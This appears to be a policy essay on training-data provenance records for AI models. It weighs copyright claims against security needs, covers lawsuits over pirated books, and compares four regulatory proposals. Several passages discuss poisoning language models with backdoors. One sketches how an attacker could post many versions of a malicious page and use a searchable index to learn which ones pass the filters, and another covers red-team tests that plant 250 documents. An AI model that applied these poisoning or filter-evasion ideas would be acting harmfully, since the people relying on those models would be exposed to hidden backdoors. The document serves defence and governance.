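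The EU's documentation rules for general-purpose models are binding but less demanding than the security agencies' advice, since listing broad categories of source can be enough. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to provide a software bill of materials, which lists software components but not training data.

Voluntary recommendations can also become binding through contracts. The payment card industry's security standard, which no government wrote, requires companies to keep an inventory of certain software and its third-party components. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers of AI could set similar requirements for data and models. A supplier that lied about its records could then be sued for breach of contract or, if the buyer was the US government, for making a false claim.

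That threat works best when a promise is easy to check. Congress has required government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware from three named Chinese companies, and an inspector can open a machine and look for those companies' chips. If a supplier certified that its training data contained no known poison and someone later found a backdoor, the buyer would have to prove that the supplier had known about the poison.

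## What would each view have developers and regulators do?

On the copyright view, developers should publish searchable records so that authors and publishers can find their work and ask for payment or removal. On the safety view, developers should keep a more detailed, mostly private log so that they can find everything that came from a bad source. A single record with two levels of access could serve both purposes. The main obstacle is that an accurate record can become evidence in a copyright suit, which gives some developers a reason not to keep one.

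### Five design choices

The table shows what supporters of each view would probably ask for if they could ignore the other side.

| Design choice | Copyright view | Safety view |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Each work, or at least each website, with its owner and licence | Each document, and the training batch it went into |
| Who sees the record | Rights-holders and the public | The developer's security staff, and an auditor bound to secrecy |
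| When someone checks it | Before copying, and when an owner suspects use | At collection, before training, and whenever a source turns out to be bad |
| Who enforces | Owners, through the courts | A regulator, or a customer with bargaining power |
| Remedy | Payment or removal | Quarantine of the data, then retraining or withdrawal of the model |

Copyright protects works, but developers train on documents, and one document can contain several works. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page that links to a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work. Software can find the link but can't determine what the licence covers. It might cover only one photograph in an article whose author has reserved all rights. A security investigator would treat that page as one document with one hash.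 The investigator would also treat five scans of the same novel as five files with five hashes, although a lawyer would count them as one work. A record that served both lawyers and investigators would need an entry for each document and a list of the works inside it.

Recording the batches adds little to the cost, because the developer can reconstruct them from its document list and random seed.

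The timing differs because security information goes out of date faster. If a developer had permission to copy a page, later events rarely change that. But the developer may learn months later that a website has changed hands, so it has to be able to search old records.

Copyright owners can enforce their own claims, but nobody can sue over a backdoor that hasn't been discovered. Enforcing provenance as a safety requirement therefore takes a regulator that inspects records before anything goes wrong, or a customer large enough to insist on an inspection.

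Copyright and safety remedies differ and can conflict. Payment can settle a copyright claim without changing the model, but it does nothing about a backdoor. An owner who objects to the use of her work wants every copy deleted, while an investigator wants a sealed copy to examine. Baack and colleagues note a similar conflict between letting creators opt out at any time and keeping a dataset that people can verify hasn't changed. A developer could delete the text but keep its address, collection time and hash. That would prove the page had been there, but an investigator could read it only if an archive still had a copy.

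### Searchable records and secret filters

An author would like to search for a title or passage and learn whether a developer had copied her book. She can't do that with the EU's list of top domains. The developer would need a searchable index of everything it had collected.

Such an index would give an attacker little help if it listed only the websites a developer crawls, because anyone can guess that developers crawl most large sites. But if it also showed which pages passed the filters, an attacker could post a thousand versions of a malicious page, look up which ones got through, and write the next batch the same way.

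Limiting the search to copyright owners wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker owns the copyright in the malicious pages he wrote and could register as a rights-holder to search for them. A developer could make the search less useful to him by checking identities, answering only after it had released the model, and saying only whether it had collected a page, not whether the page had passed the filters. That limited answer would be enough for some copyright claims. In *Bartz*, Anthropic's liability came from downloading and keeping pirated books, whether or not it trained on them. An owner who objects to the training itself would also need to know whether the developer trained on the work.

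Banerjee and Aarne would restrict knowledge of the filters even inside the company. Separate teams would build separate filters, so a disloyal employee couldn't learn how the whole system works. They acknowledge this would make the teams less productive, could lead to worse filters, and would give a lot of power to the few people who knew the full system.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) warn in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that someone who stole a developer's pretraining data might be able to build a model that performs about as well. A list of sources would reveal less than the data itself, but competitors would still learn something from it.

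However, secret filters are hard to trust. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes its training data, notes that leading developers have warned that their models might help people write malware or design weapons. If so, EleutherAI argues, auditors need to be able to check that these developers filter material on these subjects out of their training data. It wrote that none of them had disclosed anything about that filtering.

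An auditor can test a filter without publishing it, so this argument supports inspection rather than publication. The case for publishing lists of sources is stronger, because outsiders can find problems the developer missed, as happened with LAION-5B.

### When records become evidence

If a developer's log showed that it had copied 100,000 registered books from a pirate site, US statutory damages would start at $75 million and could reach $15 billion. There is good evidence that this kind of risk makes developers publish less about their data, but much less evidence that it makes them keep worse records.

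In their report on a June 2024 meeting of 30 researchers and practitioners, organised by EleutherAI and Mozilla, Baack and colleagues write that both companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less about their datasets. EleutherAI says researchers at some companies blamed lawsuits for stopping them from publishing work on training data. It believes the lawsuits drastically reduced transparency without meaningfully changing where developers got their data.

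These accounts are credible, but they come from people who favour openness or who had to explain their own silence. Secrecy also protects companies from competitors, and Baack and colleagues describe the lawsuits as only one of several causes.

Publishing training data can expose a developer to pressure from rights-holders. EleutherAI openly released The Pile, a data collection that included Books3, a set of pirated books. According to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*, the pirated books became a liability for developers that had used the collection, and pressure from rights-holders forced the collection offline. Rights-holders would have found it much harder to pursue a company that had trained on the same books in secret.

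The nearest thing to evidence that someone has destroyed provenance records comes from a lawsuit against Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports that the authors suing Meta allege an employee admitted removing copyright information from Library Genesis books to "conceal widespread copyright infringement". If that is true, fear of copyright claims led someone to strip information about origin from a training set, and a security team would have lost that information too.

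OpenAI's deletion of two datasets of pirated books is harder to interpret. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025), the authors suing the company already had some of its Slack messages and emails about the deletion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she thought these were likely to help show whether any infringement was wilful.

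District Judge Sidney Stein reversed that order in February 2026, finding that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege" (MLex, *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge*, 2026). The lawyers' discussions can therefore stay private, and the public still doesn't know why OpenAI deleted the books.

Before the reversal, *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described the developers' position as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't". Judge Alsup had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books, and Wang was treating OpenAI's deletion of pirated books as possible evidence against it.

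That complaint is fair for the books, but it doesn't apply to provenance records. A developer can delete a pirated book and keep a record of what it deleted and when. Neither judge penalised a company for doing that.

The incentive also varies between developers. One that buys or licenses its data has good reason to keep proof, since Alsup counted gaps in the evidence as points against Anthropic. Developers with dubious sources are the most tempted to keep poor records, and a security investigator would most want to examine those sources.

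### Could the law protect honest record-keeping?

Longpre and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose their data. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of lawmakers giving social media platforms a reason to be more transparent.

It is hard to decide what the safe harbour should cover. If showing a log to a regulator made a company immune from copyright claims, authors would lose their rights for the sake of other people's security. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using the auditor's report in court but still let them demand the developer's own log. Authors would lose nothing under that rule, but keeping the log would still be risky for the developer, so the rule wouldn't solve the problem.

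A legal duty to keep the log would probably work better. A developer would gain nothing by throwing its records away if the fine for missing records were as large as the damages it might avoid by having none. The narrow protection would still be useful, because staff could discuss weaknesses with an auditor more openly.

Banerjee and Aarne want a different safe harbour, for developers that warn each other about poisoning attacks. These developers could otherwise be accused of sharing commercially sensitive information in breach of competition law. Under their proposal, the US Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies could exchange warnings with explicit legal protection. One lab could then tell the others about a hijacked website the same day. The protection wouldn't affect copyright claims.

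### Four proposals

Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal is the most demanding. Developers that spent more than a set amount on training a frontier model would have to confidentially disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor. They would also have to filter out harmful content, using criteria from government safety agencies, and guard their datasets as carefully as their model weights. Companies that sell data would have to report their datasets too, and verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts.

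They would phase these rules in, starting with canary tokens. These are unique strings that the owner of dangerous material, such as a document useful for making weapons, puts into the text and registers with a regulator. Developers would have to search for the strings and exclude any document containing one. Reporting and customer checks would come next, then mandatory filtering and dataset security if they proved necessary. This order suits the team's main concern, that models will learn dangerous skills. It is less suited to preventing poisoning, because an attacker won't register a token and dataset security, which would be one of the best early defences against tampering, comes last.

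Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards, written by NIST, that would include provenance tracking. The standards would have three levels, based on the attacker a developer needs to withstand.

| Level | Attacker's budget | Attacker's team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1 million | About 10 experienced professionals |
| 2 | Up to $10 million | About 100 people for a year |
| 3 | Close to $1 billion | 1,000 people for several years |

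They would also have the US government test developers' defences. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into the systems that hold training data. Private security firms, given access, would try to poison a model on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be classified, but participating companies would share anonymised lessons.

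Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test pretraining attacks, because the poison has to survive all the later training. Hu and colleagues have since run such a test on small models. The exercises could also measure how much provenance records help in practice, which matters a great deal to the safety view. A test team could plant 250 documents in a copy of the developer's pipeline, reveal the resulting behaviour, and time how long staff took to find the source with and without the log.

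The Data Foundation would start with government. It wants provenance requirements for federal AI systems, the AI that agencies buy and the research they fund, and an oversight body with the power to enforce them. Federal agencies have more than 1,700 uses for AI, so a purchasing rule would affect many suppliers without a law covering the whole industry. The group wants provenance for several reasons, including accountability, fairness and security, so its rules wouldn't necessarily produce the page-level log that an investigator needs.

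The fourth proposal is a technical standard that companies could adopt without any new law. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, Walmart and Mastercard, wrote the first version and took it to OASIS, an organisation that develops open standards. Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the OASIS committee, describes the standard's eight areas in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Her list of baseline fields includes licensing and intellectual property but no file hash.

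OASIS's *Call for Participation* presents its data provenance standard mainly as a tool for legal compliance, privacy and business efficiency. But an NSA employee helped propose the committee, and the charter says the standard could lead to an AI bill of materials. The committee hoped to finish by late 2025, but its first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond. The draft needed five votes and got six (OASIS, 2026).

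### What would change for each kind of data?

| Proposal | Web crawls | Contractors | Synthetic data | Public dataset hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | An auditor inspects them, and developers must filter them | Vendors report datasets and identify buyers | Developers report it and secure the software that generates it | Large downloads may require identification |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Developers log addresses and times | Developers check suppliers more closely | Developers log which model wrote each example | Little direct change |
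| Data Foundation | Government suppliers keep records | The same | The same | Federally funded datasets come with records |
| OASIS standard | A label for the collection | A label with each delivery | The label says how someone generated it | Labels that software can read |

For web crawls, the hard part of mandatory reporting is using the data developers hand over. An auditor with 100 employees who each read 500 documents a day would need about 550 years to read ten billion. The auditor would have to rely on software that searched for known bad sites or suspicious text, and a log of addresses and times like the one Banerjee and Aarne recommend would make the search much easier.

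The OASIS standard was designed for business databases. Its charter calls for labels on databases, tables and columns. In a table with one web page per row, a single label could cover the whole column of text, so it wouldn't identify a bad page. The charter also leaves users to decide whether data contains misinformation.

Hausenloy and colleagues would have data contractors check their customers' identities, so that nobody could secretly buy the data to build a dangerous model. These checks would not stop poisoning, because a developer worried about poisoned examples needs to check the contractor, as Sherman's "know your supplier" advice recommends.

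The OASIS label would at least give buyers a standard set of questions. In IBM's tests of the alliance's standard, clearing outside data for use took 58% less time, and clearing IBM's own data took 62% less. Savings like these could persuade companies to adopt the standard voluntarily, but they don't show that it catches bad data, and a dishonest supplier could write a false label.

Synthetic data is a weak point in any system that monitors data transfers. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could generate it in secret, with no crawler or vendor for a regulator to monitor. Banerjee and Aarne's rule doesn't depend on a sale, because the developer logs the model's name when it generates each example. Developers could do this easily, but outsiders would find it hard to verify.

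One bad upload to a dataset hub can reach many developers. Hausenloy and colleagues count marketplaces such as Kaggle as vendors, so a student might have to show identification to download a large dataset. That would burden the wrong person, since it is the attacker who uploads poisoned data. Hubs could instead require uploaders to state their sources, and could publish a hash of every version. OASIS says that Hugging Face's documentation pages for models already include the alliance's framework, though volunteers would still fill in much of the information.

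### Who would bear the cost?

The fields that security investigators need are easier to fill in than the ones rights-holders need. Software can record a page's address, collection time and hash as it collects the page, but working out who owns the text often requires a person, and sometimes a lawyer.

EleutherAI's Common Pile gives an idea of the work involved. EleutherAI and a dozen partners spent two years assembling eight terabytes of text that was openly licensed or out of copyright. They found automatic licence checks too unreliable for most sources other than code, so they relied on trusted records and manual checks. They also had to look for "laundered" licences, where someone has put an open licence on work they don't own.

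Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. In smaller tests, though, models trained on the Common Pile did worse than those trained on FineWeb, a dataset selected from a much larger pool of web pages.

Some ownership questions may have no practical answer. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 American books from 1929 to 1989 are out of copyright because nobody renewed their registration, but no one has identified which books they are. Even at one minute per website, checking ownership across a crawl of 20 million domains would take about 170 years of full-time work.

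Friedman and Leiserson listed the licence as one of the easier fields to fill in, but they meant the licence for a whole dataset, which can differ from the licences on its contents. Baack and colleagues say many people think the Allen Institute's Dolma dataset is openly licensed because the collection has an open licence, even though the text inside it doesn't.

Longpre and colleagues' comparison of existing libraries suggests that developers can't yet get wide coverage, rich detail and accuracy together. Common Crawl's records are accurate and cover much of the web but contain little detail. Hugging Face covers many datasets, but its accuracy is uneven. The Data Provenance Initiative's records are detailed and accurate, but they cover far fewer datasets because experts have to write them.

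Small and open projects would find strict rules hardest to meet. Baack and colleagues point out that many rely on volunteers in different countries and have no legal organisation behind them. It isn't clear who would sign a certificate or pay a fine for such a project. An open project also exposes its mistakes to anyone who wants to sue, while a closed company with the same data does not. A rule that applied equally to both could therefore drive out the developers who already disclose the most.

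For this reason, Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt cheaper training runs, and Banerjee and Aarne would cover only frontier developers. A threshold based on training compute would have a similar effect, but it would exempt every model in the pretraining experiments on poisoning. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10^22 calculations to train, roughly 500 times less than the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

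The threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect the most widely used models at a reasonable cost. It makes less sense for small coding agents that can run commands on someone's computer, or for dataset builders, who may not train any models. A rule based on risk could cover a small model with access to company systems, or a dataset that thousands of developers had downloaded.

The duty should also depend on a project's resources. A volunteer group can publish hashes, version numbers, collection dates and a list of sources with little effort. Requiring the group to establish who owns every page would probably stop it from publishing web datasets at all.

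### One record with two levels of access

A compromise between the two views would have developers keep one entry for each document, recording everything they know about its origin, licence and processing. The public would see dataset names and versions, domains and crawl dates. Copyright owners could search for their own work. Auditors and regulators would also see individual pages, private suppliers, filters and training batches.

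This would work well for the programming tutorial website that changed hands. Once a security firm exposed the site, anyone could look up which developers had crawled it. A regulator could then ask each of them to search its log and name every model trained on pages collected after the sale. A public list of domains wouldn't show which models had used those pages, and if the logs were entirely private, everyone would have to wait for the developers to come forward.

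A novelist would find the system harder to use. A title search would miss a copy that a crawler had found on a website under another name, so the search would have to compare passages of text. She would also need to know where the copy came from, because the ruling in *Bartz* depended on whether Anthropic had bought or pirated each book. An auditor could tell her the source without showing her the rest of the record.

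The hashes would still get less outside scrutiny than the copyright fields, so an auditor would have to check them. The auditor could pick 1,000 documents at random and recompute their hashes. If 1% of the recorded hashes were wrong, the chance of missing every error would be about 0.004%. This check would expose careless record-keeping, but it would almost certainly miss 250 false entries among ten billion.

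Lawsuits would be a further problem for the arrangement, because a US court can order a company to show confidential documents to the other side's lawyers. Newspapers' lawyers have already searched OpenAI's training data. The confidential level would keep out competitors and most attackers, but not authors who sue. A developer with pirated books would therefore still be better off without a log, unless the law required it to keep one.
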